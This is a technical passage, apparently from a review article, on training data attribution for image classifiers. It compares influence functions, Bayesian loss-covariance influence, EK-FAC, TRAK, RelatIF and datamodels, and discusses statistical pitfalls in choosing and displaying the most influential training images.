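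Koh and Liang also tested the formula on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST without fully converging. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a correlation of 0.86. However, after removing each image, they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again, so the test left out most of the randomness of training a new network.

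### From the derivative to a loss covariance

H often has no usable inverse in a large network, because the training loss is flat in many directions. In the earlier two-weight example, the training loss has curvature 7 along the first weight and none along the second, so computing H⁻¹ would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a positive constant to every curvature before inverting.

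Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse by replacing the single best setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings. Suppose the probability of w is proportional to exp(−L_c(w)) times a prior that does not depend on c. Writing ℓ and ℓ′ for the losses on the candidate and the reference, the average loss on the reference is

$$E_c[\ell'] = \frac{E\big[\ell'\, e^{-(c-1)\ell}\big]}{E\big[e^{-(c-1)\ell}\big]}$$

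where the averages on the right use c = 1. Differentiating at c = 1 gives

$$-E[\ell'\,\ell] + E[\ell']\,E[\ell] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, \ell')$$

In the sign convention of Kreer and colleagues, the Bayesian influence function is minus the loss covariance. The sign is negative because giving the candidate image more weight makes parameter settings with a high loss on it less probable, so if the loss on the reference image is also high at those settings, the average loss on the reference falls.

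In the four perturbed copies from the two-weight example, candidate C's loss changes by 2, −2, 2 and −2, and the reference's loss changes by 1.71, −0.29, 0.29 and −1.71, so their covariance is 2. If C's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the probability of each copy in which C's loss is high falls from 0.25 to 0.201, and the probability of each of the other two rises to 0.299. The reference's average loss then falls by 0.197, close to the 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 predicted from the covariance.

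The identity is exact and requires neither a minimum nor a Hessian. But it describes an average over a distribution of weights, while a retrained network is a single result of gradient descent. Kreer and colleagues expect the two to agree if gradient-based training approximates Bayesian inference, which is a hypothesis. The localised version also differs from retraining because it keeps the distribution centred on the existing weights when c changes, whereas retraining usually starts from scratch.

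For small perturbations, the normal approximation from the last section connects the two kinds of influence. With inverse temperature β, the derivative becomes −β times the covariance, and the leading term of β times the covariance is

$$g'^\top\Big(H + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} I\Big)^{-1} g$$

which is the influence function with damping γ/β. In the two-weight example, with β and γ both equal to 1, it gives 0.75 for A, −0.5 for B and 2 for C, exactly the loss covariances found earlier.

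This agreement requires the trained weights to be at a local minimum of the training loss and the damped Hessian to be positive in every direction. The perturbations must also be small enough that the curvature of the individual losses adds little. Without localisation, the gradient term shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of training images, and the next term shrinks as 1/n², so the agreement improves with more data. Kreer and colleagues stress that the assumption of an invertible Hessian fails for deep networks.

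Only a candidate that was in the training set can be removed from it. For a held-out image, such as those in Adam and colleagues' ImageNet rows, c is 0, and the derivative estimates the effect of starting to train on it.

### How EK-FAC and TRAK approximate the curvature

Even a network with about 2 million weights has a Hessian with about 4 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from the Fisher information matrix and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it treats the activations and the gradients with respect to the layer's outputs as independent, so it can store one small matrix for the activations and another for the gradients.

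For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two small matrices have 5 million entries together, while the exact matrix has 4 trillion. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the directions given by the small matrices, which corrects some of the error. Using more data does not remove the rest. The method covers only fully connected and convolutional layers, which is a smaller limitation for image classifiers than for language models.

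Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, take a different route, by turning the network into a logistic regression. They use the output log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, and approximate it as a linear function of the weights. Each image's gradient of this output then serves as its list of input features. A random projection compresses the gradient to a manageable length while roughly preserving dot products. If φ is the compressed gradient, the score from a single model is

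$$\phi(z')^\top \Big(\sum_k \phi(z_k)\,\phi(z_k)^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi(z)\,(1 - p_z)$$

The sum over the training images replaces the Hessian. The factor 1 − p_z is the probability that the classifier gives to labels other than the candidate's correct one, so badly fitted candidates still get larger scores, other things being equal. The score has no such factor for the reference image, but adding one would not change how the candidates rank for that reference.

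Park and colleagues average these scores over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data. They do this because networks trained on the same images with different random seeds can behave differently, and no training image can explain that difference. TRAK's last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

### Relative influence and loss correlation

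Influence functions share the gradient dot product's weakness for images with long gradients. *RelatIF* addresses it by asking which training image could change the reference's loss most without changing the rest of the model by more than a fixed amount. Changing the candidate's weight by ε changes the reference's loss by about −εI(z, z′). The expected squared change in the model's losses, with labels drawn from its own predictions, is ε²I(z, z). Limiting that change to δ² therefore limits ε to δ/√I(z, z), and the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

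$$\frac{|I(z,z')|}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}$$

Without the absolute value, this is the loss-normalised form of relative influence. It ranks candidates in the same order as the leading-order loss correlation, because the correlation's extra divisor, √I(z′, z′), is constant for a given reference. The two-weight example confirms this.

| Candidate | Influence | Influence on itself | Relative influence | Loss correlation |
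|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| B | −0.5 | 8.5 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Dividing the relative influences by 1.22, the square root of the reference image's influence on itself, gives the correlations. The rankings can still differ in practice, because *RelatIF* uses the Fisher matrix with its own damping, and a loss correlation also includes the effects of larger perturbations.

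The derivation implies that ranking training images by loss correlation, the similarity score, approximately ranks them by their effect on the reference relative to their effect on everything else, so an image with the largest total effect can still rank low.

*RelatIF* tested this on a logistic regression for MNIST. For each of 100 random test images, it removed the training image that a method ranked first and retrained the model with the same random seed. The changes below are averages, with standard errors for the test image's loss.

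| How the removed image was chosen | Rise in the test image's loss | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, loss-normalised | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes over the training set. Removing the image with the highest relative influence had about 80% of the effect of removing the most influential one, with less than a tenth of the side effects. Removing the nearest neighbour had less than half the effect. The standard errors are large, though, and the model, unlike a deep network, is simple enough to have a single best solution.

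On CIFAR-10, *RelatIF* used a small convolutional network and didn't retrain it. Across 10,000 test images, the top-five lists by plain influence contained only 4,869 different training images, while those by relative influence, which favours more specific images, contained 26,550. Relative influence still rarely picked the closest images, as its top lists overlapped with the nearest neighbours by only 2.6% to 5.6%, compared with 26% to 35% for the logistic regression on MNIST.

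### Scoring predictions of retraining

Removing images one at a time is slow, and each removal has a tiny effect. Park and colleagues therefore test influence scores by retraining on many random subsets of the training images. For each subset, they add up the scores of its images and use the total to predict the retrained model's output on the reference. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between these totals and the models' outputs across subsets, averaged over many references.

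Suppose a method gives four training images, P, Q, R and S, scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2 for some reference image. There are six ways to train on two of the four.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Reference's loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 6 | 0.3 |
| P, R | 5 | 0.2 |
| Q, R | 3 | 0.6 |
| P, S | 2 | 0.9 |
| Q, S | 0 | 0.8 |
| R, S | −1 | 1.4 |

A higher sum should mean a lower loss. The method puts two neighbouring pairs of subsets in the wrong order, and the rank correlation (with the sign of the loss reversed) is 0.89. If the method had swapped the scores of P and Q, so that Q ranked first, the correlation would fall only to 0.83. A method can therefore do well on this test and still rank the wrong image first, and with thousands of training images, each one affects the result far less.

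In 2023, Park and colleagues tested how well several methods predict the results of retraining. They used 100 subsets, each containing half the training set, and trained five networks on each subset to average out random differences. With 2,000 references per dataset, they found that influence functions, gradient agreement and similarity between activations could not make meaningful predictions for networks such as a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. TRAK did about as well as fitting the scores directly to retraining results, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Most of TRAK's top images had the reference's label, so a list of top images can look sensible whether or not the method predicts retraining well.

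### A retraining test of the loss covariance

In a paper updated in March 2026, Kreer and colleagues tested Bayesian influence in the same general way. They computed scores for a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images as references. They then trained 100 new networks on random subsets. They repeated the procedure with five seeds.

Bayesian influence and EK-FAC performed similarly, and both consistently beat TRAK and the gradient dot product. Bayesian influence was slightly better when the training sets were small and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when they were large. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network.

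This is the best direct evidence that loss covariances predict the effects of training images on a photograph classifier, and that they do so better than a plain gradient dot product. It is weaker evidence about TRAK, which Kreer and colleagues included mainly for reference. They used TRAK with a single network, without the averaging that Park and colleagues consider part of the method, and they acknowledge that averaging might have improved its results.

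The results also varied considerably between seeds, while the methods other than TRAK tended to rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the linear datamodelling score is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the real effect of individual training images.

Part of the problem may be how Kreer and colleagues computed the score. Park and colleagues fix a reference image and compare training subsets. The formula Kreer and colleagues give instead fixes a training subset, correlates the actual and predicted losses across the 10,000 test images, and then averages over the subsets. A method could do well on this version by predicting which test images are hard, even if it could not tell which training subset would be better for any of them.

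The retrained networks also had only one pass of training, after a short warm-up on 2,500 other images, while the network under study had eight passes over the data. In the smallest setting that Kreer and colleagues describe for their sampler tests, a subset had about 475 images, less than half of one training batch. Such a network has barely begun to learn from its subset, whereas the influence function assumes that the network has been trained to a minimum of the loss.

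The top five can also be unreliable even when predictions for subsets are good. The published settings are four chains of 100 draws, with each step removing 5% of the displacement from the trained weights. By the calculation used earlier for the other experiments, that is equivalent to about 20 independent draws, and the typical error in a single loss correlation would be about 0.2. Much of this error cancels when one adds up scores for thousands of images, but it doesn't cancel in a ranking. Among thousands of unrelated candidates, some would have estimated correlations well above 0.5 by chance.

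Bayesian influence lost its advantage over gradients on a small language model. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, it scored 0.11 after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.20 for the gradient dot product and 0.22 for EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. The evidence so far that sampling improves on gradients comes from one small image network.

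### Lemons, oranges and the sign of influence

Kreer and colleagues also compared Bayesian influence with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, using ImageNet training images as candidates. In three of their four examples, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential. For an image of a fox terrier, both ranked other terriers highly. The agreement is reassuring because the methods compute their scores very differently, but four examples are very few.

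Bayesian influence predicted that training on pictures of oranges would lower the loss on a picture of a lemon, while EK-FAC predicted that it would raise it. A similar reversal occurred for a picture of a seabird. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both predictions may be right at different levels of detail. Training on any picture of fruit may help the network recognise fruit in general, but training on an orange may also make it less likely to predict the label "lemon".

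Damping alone could produce such a reversal. In the two-weight example with β = 1, candidate B's score is

$$\frac{12}{7+\gamma} - \frac{2}{\gamma}$$

which is negative when γ is below 1.4 and positive when it is above. Suppose the first weight helps the network recognise fruit and the second separates lemons from oranges. With little damping, the steep curvature along the first weight shrinks its contribution, and what remains is mostly the contrast between lemons and oranges. Strong damping treats the two weights more equally, and the shared fruit direction can win.

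The settings fit this explanation. For Inception-v1, Kreer and colleagues used γ = 1,000 and nβ = 10, which is equivalent to a damping of 100 if curvature is measured on the average training loss. In the CIFAR-10 test, the equivalent damping was 50, while they set EK-FAC's damping to 10⁻⁸. But the last layer alone would tend to make oranges harmful under any damping, since a network that confuses lemons with oranges has opposed residuals for them. The shared direction would therefore have to come from earlier layers or from effects the first-order formula omits.

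Running EK-FAC with much stronger damping would test the explanation, as would varying the sampler's settings, which Kreer and colleagues propose. Neither test would show which sign is correct for a real network. Finding that out would require retraining without the oranges, and the result could depend on how long the new network trains, since Kreer and colleagues suspect that the shared benefit appears mainly early in training.

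The two methods also differed in their lowest-ranked images. EK-FAC's most harmful images were easier to interpret than those from Bayesian influence, and their scores were often about as large in magnitude as those of its most helpful images. The negative scores from Bayesian influence were typically about a tenth as large as the positive ones. Someone looking for the training images behind a mistake would probably learn more from EK-FAC, at least with these settings.

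### One image against the randomness of training

A more basic objection is that a single image's influence may be too small to matter. Two networks trained on exactly the same images can have different losses on a reference image, because they start from different random weights and see the training images in a different order. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, and removing a certain image raises the loss by 0.01, about the average effect of the most influential image in the MNIST experiment. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.005 would require training 3,200 networks with the image and 3,200 without it.

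The large variation between seeds in the ResNet-9 test makes this objection hard to dismiss. Kreer and colleagues point to a reply by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who proposed distributional training data attribution in 2025. In their account, training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible networks, and an image's influence is the change in that distribution when the image is removed. Measures of this change include the shift in the average loss and a distance between the two distributions. Kreer and colleagues present Bayesian influence as a special case that measures the shift in the average.

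Defining influence as an average effect over training runs gives it a clear meaning even when training is random. An effect of 0.01 on the average loss is real even if individual networks vary widely around that average. But the average describes how the training procedure tends to behave on the data, rather than why a particular classifier gave its answer. For a user who has one trained classifier, a shift much smaller than the spread between seeds explains little of its loss on the reference image. A group of images with a larger combined effect would explain more.

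### Influence measured by retraining

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured effects on the average directly, which took an enormous amount of computation. They trained 300,000 ResNet-9 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each test image, they then fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts a network's margin on that image from which training images were in its subset. The margin is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class. Each training image gets one coefficient, which estimates how much its presence raises or lowers the margin on average. A penalty keeps most coefficients at zero.

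On new random halves, the datamodels' predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. When Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96. Because they removed the images deliberately, this second test supports a causal reading of the coefficients, at least for groups.

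The images with the largest coefficients consistently looked like the test image. Those with positive coefficients usually had the same label as the test image, and those with negative coefficients were usually similar pictures from other classes. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues found that influence functions and similar approximations often failed to identify training images that resembled the test image.

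Koh and Liang found that training images of dogs helped a model classify an image of a clownfish, so dissimilar images can have real influence when only the top layer is trained. But for whole networks trained on CIFAR-10, retraining suggests that the most influential images are similar ones. If an influence function lists unrelated images for such a network, a poor estimate is therefore a more likely explanation than real influence. The retraining finding dates from 2022 and concerns the approximations used then, so it may not apply to EK-FAC or Bayesian influence.

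Looking similar is still not enough to make an image influential. For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues searched for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify it on average. They used the datamodels to choose the groups and retrained to check the results. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough, and for 20% it took fewer than 40. When they instead chose the groups by influence functions, TracIn or distance between activations, they had to remove more than 600 images to flip 20% of the predictions, even with the best of these methods. So the nearest images by activation included many whose removal made little difference.

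These group sizes also mean that, for most test images, no five training images would have been enough to change the answer. The five listed may each have contributed, but so did many others.

Redundancy is one reason why a training image can be similar to the reference but have little influence on the classifier's prediction for it. If the training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of the reference's subject, the loss on each one varies closely with the loss on the reference, and this correlation stays high however many copies there are. Removing one photograph changes little because nine remain, but removing all ten may change the prediction.

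Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to networks trained on random halves of the data and to networks trained on random tenths. For one test image, the datamodel from tenths found a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel from halves had missed. A near-duplicate in a random tenth usually appears without its copies, so its own effect is easier to see. In other cases, the datamodel from halves found similar images that the one from tenths missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets bring out relationships that depend on larger groups of images. A training image's influence on a reference therefore depends on which other images the network trains on, and a score that compares two images at a time cannot fully capture that.

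## Choosing, filtering and displaying the top-ranked images

Each of these scores assigns a number to every candidate image. Selecting and displaying five of those images takes several more decisions, and papers often leave some of those decisions unreported. Two people using the same classifier and score could publish very different rows of images.

### Which images can appear in a row

Only training images can have influenced the classifier, so a row of held-out images cannot show which images influenced it. The choice of candidate pool also determines how many candidates share the reference's class. Adam and colleagues took 10,000 validation images at random from 1,000 classes, so a typical reference has only about ten other candidates with its label. Their appendix shows the top 15 candidates for references from a set of 2,500 images, where a typical reference has two or three candidates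 with its label. Most images in those rows must therefore come from other classes, whatever the classifier has learned. In the full ImageNet training set, a reference has nearly 1,300 candidates with its label, and they could fill all 15 places.

Mixing training and held-out images in one pool is risky with an unnormalised score. The classifier usually fits training images better, so held-out images tend to have larger gradients and would probably take most of the top ranks. The reference image also has to be removed from the pool, since its correlation with itself is 1.

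### The label and the layers behind the score

The choice between the reference's true and predicted labels matters only when the classifier is wrong, which can happen often. The ResNet-50 in Garima and colleagues' ImageNet examples had an accuracy of 73%. It classified one of their five references, a microphone, as a band-aid. The top proponents of that reference are microphones of a different style, and Garima and colleagues suggest that adding training images more like the reference might correct the mistake. Ranking for the label "band-aid" would instead bring up images that support the mistake.

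Held-out candidates need a label too. With true labels, the misclassified candidates have the longest gradients. Using predicted labels avoids the longest of these gradients, because the predicted class always has the highest probability, but the row then reflects the classifier's predictions for the candidates as well as for the reference.

The choice of layers alone can nearly determine the result. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer for their ImageNet examples and observed that the proponents mostly had the same label as the reference image, as expected from the residual factor.

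### How noise in the last layer reveals the labels

Two images can also have highly correlated losses because they share a label. Adam and colleagues warn that this effect, which comes from noise in the last layer's weights, can dominate the correlations under some sampler settings.

The three-class classifier from earlier shows how this happens. Suppose the sampler adds 0.1 to both of the last-layer weights for "cat".

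| Activations | Label | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | cat | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| (1.5, 1) | cat | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| (0, 3) | cat | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| (1.5, 1) | dog | 1.18 | 1.31 |

The classifier is 95% sure that the picture with activations (0, 3) is a truck, but the loss on that picture falls along with the losses on the other two pictures labelled "cat". The picture labelled "dog" has the same activations as one of the pictures labelled "cat", but the loss on it rises.

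The label matters even more in an untrained classifier with 1,000 classes. Each class gets a probability of about 0.001, so the residual is about −0.999 for the label and 0.001 for every other class. Noise in the last layer therefore changes an image's loss almost entirely through the weights for its label. The losses of two images labelled "cat" change almost identically, because they depend on the same noisy weights and an untrained network usually gives different images similar activations. The loss of an image labelled "dog" depends mostly on separate noise in the "dog" weights.

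This probably explains why ten sampling steps on an untrained model were enough to recover every label. Ten steps are enough to match losses that are almost perfectly correlated, though far too few to estimate a moderate correlation.

Training weakens the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. A simple check is to give the reference a different label, such as "truck", and rank the candidates again. If the top-ranked images are now mostly trucks, the label is driving the ranking. When images are ranked by loss correlation, this takes little extra computation because each forward pass already gives the probability of every class.

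### What each remedy hides

One remedy is to drop every pair of images with the same label. Adam and colleagues did this for their map of ImageNet, which they made with UMAP, a program that places each image close to its nearest neighbours. They removed same-label pairs before UMAP computed the neighbours, so two images of one class can end up close together only through neighbours from other classes. They also left out these pairs when they measured how often neighbours belong to related classes. They don't describe such a filter for their rows of top-ranked images, so the artefact may have affected those rows.

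Dropping same-label pairs may remove the best matches. The results for a picture of a dog can no longer include other pictures of the same breed or a near-duplicate. This matters less on ImageNet, which has separate classes for many breeds, than on CIFAR-10, where all dogs have one label.

The labels still affect the order of the remaining candidates. If the classifier confuses cats with dogs, the residual factor puts the dogs it nearly mistakes for cats at the bottom of the list for a cat image, even though these may look the most like the reference.

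Another remedy is to leave out the last layer, either by computing gradients only for earlier weights or by holding the last layer fixed while sampling. Adam and colleagues note that gradient and activation methods often leave it out for this reason. This removes the direct effect shown in the table, but the labels still affect the earlier layers because the chain rule passes back the residual multiplied by the last layer's weights. In the three-class example, the signals passed back for the two cat pictures are (−0.42, 0.42) and (−0.68, 0.68), which point the same way. Relabelling the second picture as a dog changes its signal to (0.32, −0.32), which points the opposite way. Leaving out the last layer also hides how that layer separates classes with similar activations.

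The remaining option is to compare the reference only with candidates that share its label. This works well for finding which cats the classifier treats alike, because sharing the label no longer gives any candidate an advantage. But it hides all connections between classes, such as the oranges that Kreer and colleagues found near the top of a lemon's list. Someone investigating a mistake would often want to see those images. Comparing only within a label also requires a large pool, because among 10,000 random ImageNet images, the top five would be about half of the candidates with the right label.

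Each reference image can be shown with two rows, one of the top-ranked candidates that share its label and one of the top-ranked candidates that don't. This hides less than any single remedy. The second row is still affected by classes that the classifier confuses, so it helps to compute that row without the last layer as well.

### Why the highest scores are usually too high

A ranking favours candidates whose scores happen to be overestimated, and the largest overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

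If 10,000 candidates were all unrelated to the reference, and their estimated correlations had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would still average about 0.39 with 100 independent draws of the weights, which give a standard error of about 0.1. With 7,500 independent draws, the highest estimate would average about 0.04. By the earlier estimate, however, the ImageNet run's 7,500 draws were equivalent to only about 790 independent ones.

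Real correlations are overestimated at the top too. Say the true correlations are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have standard error s. A candidate with an estimated correlation of r then has an expected true correlation of

$$r\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

The table uses τ = 0.1 and 10,000 candidates. It is only an illustration, because real errors are neither exactly normal nor independent.

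| Independent draws | Standard error | Highest estimate if all candidates are unrelated | Highest estimate if τ = 0.1 | Expected true correlation of that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 790 | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 7,500 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

With 100 draws, the top candidate's correlation is on average half of what the program reports.

The errors in the estimated correlations are not independent, because every estimate uses the same perturbed copies of the model. If the losses on 20 pictures of snowy mountains move together, and by chance they also move with the reference's loss in the sampled copies, all 20 correlations will be too high by a similar amount. The row would then show five snowy mountains, so a row whose pictures resemble each other can still be the result of noise.

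A split-sample check can catch this. The ImageNet run used 15 separate chains, so one could rank the candidates with eight of them and recompute the correlations of the top five with the other seven. The recomputed correlations are fairer to report because they weren't used to select the images. The split should be between chains because neighbouring draws within a chain are too similar to serve as independent evidence. One could also rank the candidates with the other seven chains and report how many of the original top five reappear. Agreement between the groups doesn't rule out errors that affect every chain, such as a sampler that spreads too little in flat directions.

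### Storing gradients and losses

Gradient scores at fixed weights have no sampling error, but storing the gradients can be a problem. The ResNet-9 that Kreer and colleagues used has 1,972,792 weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, one loss gradient takes up 7.9 megabytes, and the gradients for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 395 gigabytes.

Random projection compresses them. Garima and colleagues multiply each gradient by a matrix G with d rows, whose entries are random normal numbers with variance 1/d. The dot product of two compressed gradients is then correct on average:

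$$E\big[(Gg)\cdot(Gg')\big] = g\cdot g'$$

With d = 4,096, the 50,000 compressed gradients take about 0.8 gigabytes. The matrix would take 32 gigabytes, so a program would generate it in pieces from a stored random seed.

Projection also adds random error. For two perpendicular gradients of length 1, the standard error of the dot product is 1/√d, or about 0.016 here. Among 50,000 unrelated candidates, the highest estimated cosine would be about 0.07 by chance. Reusing the projection matrix reproduces the same errors, so a split-sample check needs a second matrix. Alternatively, one can use the compressed gradients to find the best few hundred candidates and then compute exact scores for those.

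For a fully connected layer, Garima and colleagues describe a faster projection that compresses the layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, each to √d numbers, and multiplies the results. With 2,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and d = 4,096, this takes about 200,000 multiplications per image instead of 8 billion. But each factor has only 64 numbers, which makes the estimates much noisier. If two images have a residual cosine of 1 and an activation cosine of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated gradient cosine rises from about 0.02 to about 0.17. Storing the uncompressed inputs and output gradients instead would take only 3,000 numbers per image and give exact scores. Garima and colleagues point out that this format doesn't suit fast nearest-neighbour search, but with 50,000 candidates a program can compare the reference with all of them.

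Loss correlations take less space. The stored losses from the ImageNet run take up 300 megabytes, and the table of all pairs takes up 400 megabytes. Kreer and colleagues mention that updating the table during sampling, without storing the losses, saves memory when there are more draws than images. But this would rule out a split-sample check afterwards, unless the program kept a separate table for each group of chains.

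### How many images to show, and how to treat copies

The number of top-ranked images per reference ranges from one in Hanawa and colleagues' tests to 15 in Adam and colleagues' appendix. Garima and colleagues show three proponents and three opponents on ImageNet, and five of each on CIFAR-10. None of these numbers is derived from the scores.

Garima and colleagues say that users should inspect enough influential examples to account for the loss on the reference. TracIn's ideal scores add up to the fall in the reference's loss, so users can calculate how much of that fall the displayed images account for. Suppose the loss fell from 6.9 to 0.4 during training, and the five highest scores add up to 0.13. Those five images then account for 2% of the fall. Because the fall is the net of positive and negative scores, it would be useful to report the total of the positive scores too. Correlations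 don't add up in this way, but a histogram of all of them, with the displayed images marked, would show whether the top five score much higher than the next 50 candidates or about the same.

Near-duplicates can take up several places in the row of displayed images. Merging them leaves room for other images, but a user interested in influence still needs to know how many copies there are, because their effects add up. Suppose four near-identical photographs each have a gradient dot product of 2 with the reference, and a different photograph has a dot product of 3. The different photograph ranks first, but a step on all four copies would lower the reference's loss by more, since their scores add up to 8. The row could show one of the copies with the label "4 copies, total score 8".

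A near-duplicate of the reference image should stay in the display even if other near-duplicates are merged. If it was in the training set, that may be the most useful thing for the user to know, because the classifier may have memorised the picture.

### Opposed or merely unrelated

The lowest-ranked images can be harder to interpret than the highest. Garima and colleagues found that the opponents of a chameleon photograph included images of an agama, which is another lizard, and of broccoli and jackfruit. The agama makes sense, because learning to call a similar animal "agama" could make the classifier less sure about the chameleon. The broccoli and jackfruit might be opponents because of their green, bumpy surfaces, or only by chance.

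An image can rank low without opposing the reference. The bottom five may be just the least related candidates if nearly all the correlations are positive, or mostly noise if most are close to zero. In the illustration with 100 independent draws, the lowest of 10,000 unrelated candidates would have an estimated correlation of about −0.39. Kreer and colleagues expect visually unrelated images to have correlations near zero, apart from a small bias because training on one label may make the model favour that label for every image. Calling a candidate opposed therefore requires a score that stays clearly below zero in a split-sample check.

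The bottom of the list isn't always noise. Adam and colleagues looked at the 30 lowest-ranked candidates for each reference and found clear colour patterns with weak localisation, which were stronger than those among the 30 highest. Blue images, for example, had especially low correlations with orange ones. Averaging over many references can reveal a pattern like this even if most images in a bottom row are there by chance.

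### Choosing the reference images

Someone who computes rows for thousands of references can easily find a few that look impressive. If only 10% of the rows from 2,500 references were coherent, there would still be 250 to choose from. Adam and colleagues describe the references in their main figure only as a selection. Their appendix adds randomly chosen references, and they published the top-ranked images for all 2,500, so readers can check whether the selected rows are typical.

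Even 20 references drawn at random are informative. If all 20 rows look coherent, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all rows would. Ideally, the person judging the rows should not know which score produced them, and should also see rows made by a simpler method.

Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that users tend to have more confidence in a prediction when they see similar examples than when they see the features that contributed to it. The choice of images therefore matters partly because a well-chosen row could increase users' trust in a classifier without telling them much about it.

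### What a figure must report

- The source and size of the candidate pool, and how many candidates have the reference's label.
- The true and predicted label of every picture, and which of the two the score used.
- The exact score and the layers it covers. For a loss correlation, this includes the sampler's settings and the approximate number of independent draws.
- Every filter, especially any that removes misclassified images or images with the reference's label.
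- The score under each picture, with some indication of how the rest of the pool scored.
- For estimated scores, the values from draws or projections that played no part in the ranking.
- The rule for merging near-duplicates, and the number of copies behind each picture.
- How the authors chose the references, with randomly drawn rows next to any hand-picked ones.
- A row of activation neighbours from the same pool, with the same filters, so that readers can see what the loss-based score adds.

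## What the neighbours show about the features a classifier uses

One row in the ImageNet experiment puts a fluffy fur coat together with fluffy animals. It is tempting to conclude that Inception-v1 uses fluffiness to classify these pictures, but that conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The losses on the pictures vary together.
2. They do so because the network carries out some of the same computation on each picture.
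3. That computation responds to fluffiness, the property the viewer noticed.
4. The network's answers depend on fluffiness.

### From tied losses to a feature

Claim 1 fails if the correlation is only sampling noise. Images can also correlate trivially because they share a label. A split-sample check and a relabelling check can detect these problems.

Claim 2 can fail even when the correlation is real, because some perturbations make the whole network worse. Suppose an image's loss in each perturbed copy changes by sD + e, where D is the overall damage to that copy, s is the image's fragility and e is a change that no other image shares. If D and e are independent and have variance 1, the loss correlation between two images is

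$$\frac{s\,s'}{\sqrt{(s^2+1)(s'^2+1)}}$$

This is 0.8 for two images with a fragility of 2, and 0.2 for two with a fragility of 0.5. Fragile images would therefore top each other's lists even if they had nothing else in common. To check for this, one can remove the part of each loss that the average loss over all candidates predicts, then rank again. A more direct test is to look for units that, when switched off, raise the losses on both the reference image and its neighbour but not on comparable images. Adam and colleagues present their kernel as a way to find hypotheses for such experiments.

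Claim 3 is doubtful because any five pictures have many properties in common. Suppose a viewer considers 50 properties of the reference image, each of which independently appears in 30% of the candidates. For a given property, the chance that at least four of five random candidates have it is about 3%. But the chance that this happens for at least one of the 50 properties is 79%, so most random rows would seem to have a theme. In a fairer test, one person would name the property after seeing the top five, and a second person, who doesn't know the scores, would look for it in the next ten candidates and in ten random ones with the same labels.

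Claim 4 can be false even if the first three are true. Suppose fur adds 1 to the raw score for "dog" and body shape adds 5, while the only other class has a raw score of 0. The network detects fur, and its losses on two furry dogs both depend on the weight attached to fur, but removing the fur only lowers the probability of "dog" from 99.8% to 99.3%. Only changing the fur in the picture, or the activation that responds to it, would reveal this.

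### What Inception-v1's neighbours have in common

In the rows that Adam and colleagues selected, the images seem to share several kinds of property. Some rows share a texture, like the fur coat and the animals. Others share a shape, such as circular objects or lines at a similar angle. There are also rows of people playing sports, dark or light brown dogs, and cluttered rooms with a similar spatial layout. One row shows electronics on a white background, but doesn't indicate whether the electronics or the background matters to the classifier.

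The properties differ from row to row, and people named them after seeing the pictures, so Adam and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a viewer's judgement. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, in which a terrier breed sits below "terrier", "dog" and "animal". For each of the 10,000 validation images, they took the 30 candidates with the highest loss correlations, leaving out those with the same label. They then measured how often a neighbour's class shared an ancestor with the reference's class at a given depth, and divided that by the base rate to get the lift.

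The neighbours shared ancestors in the class hierarchy with the reference image more often than expected by chance. The lift, which is the observed rate of sharing divided by the base rate, was higher for references whose classes lie deeper in the hierarchy. It peaked for ancestors at intermediate depths. Lift must fall near the top because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, and almost any two images share a very general ancestor.

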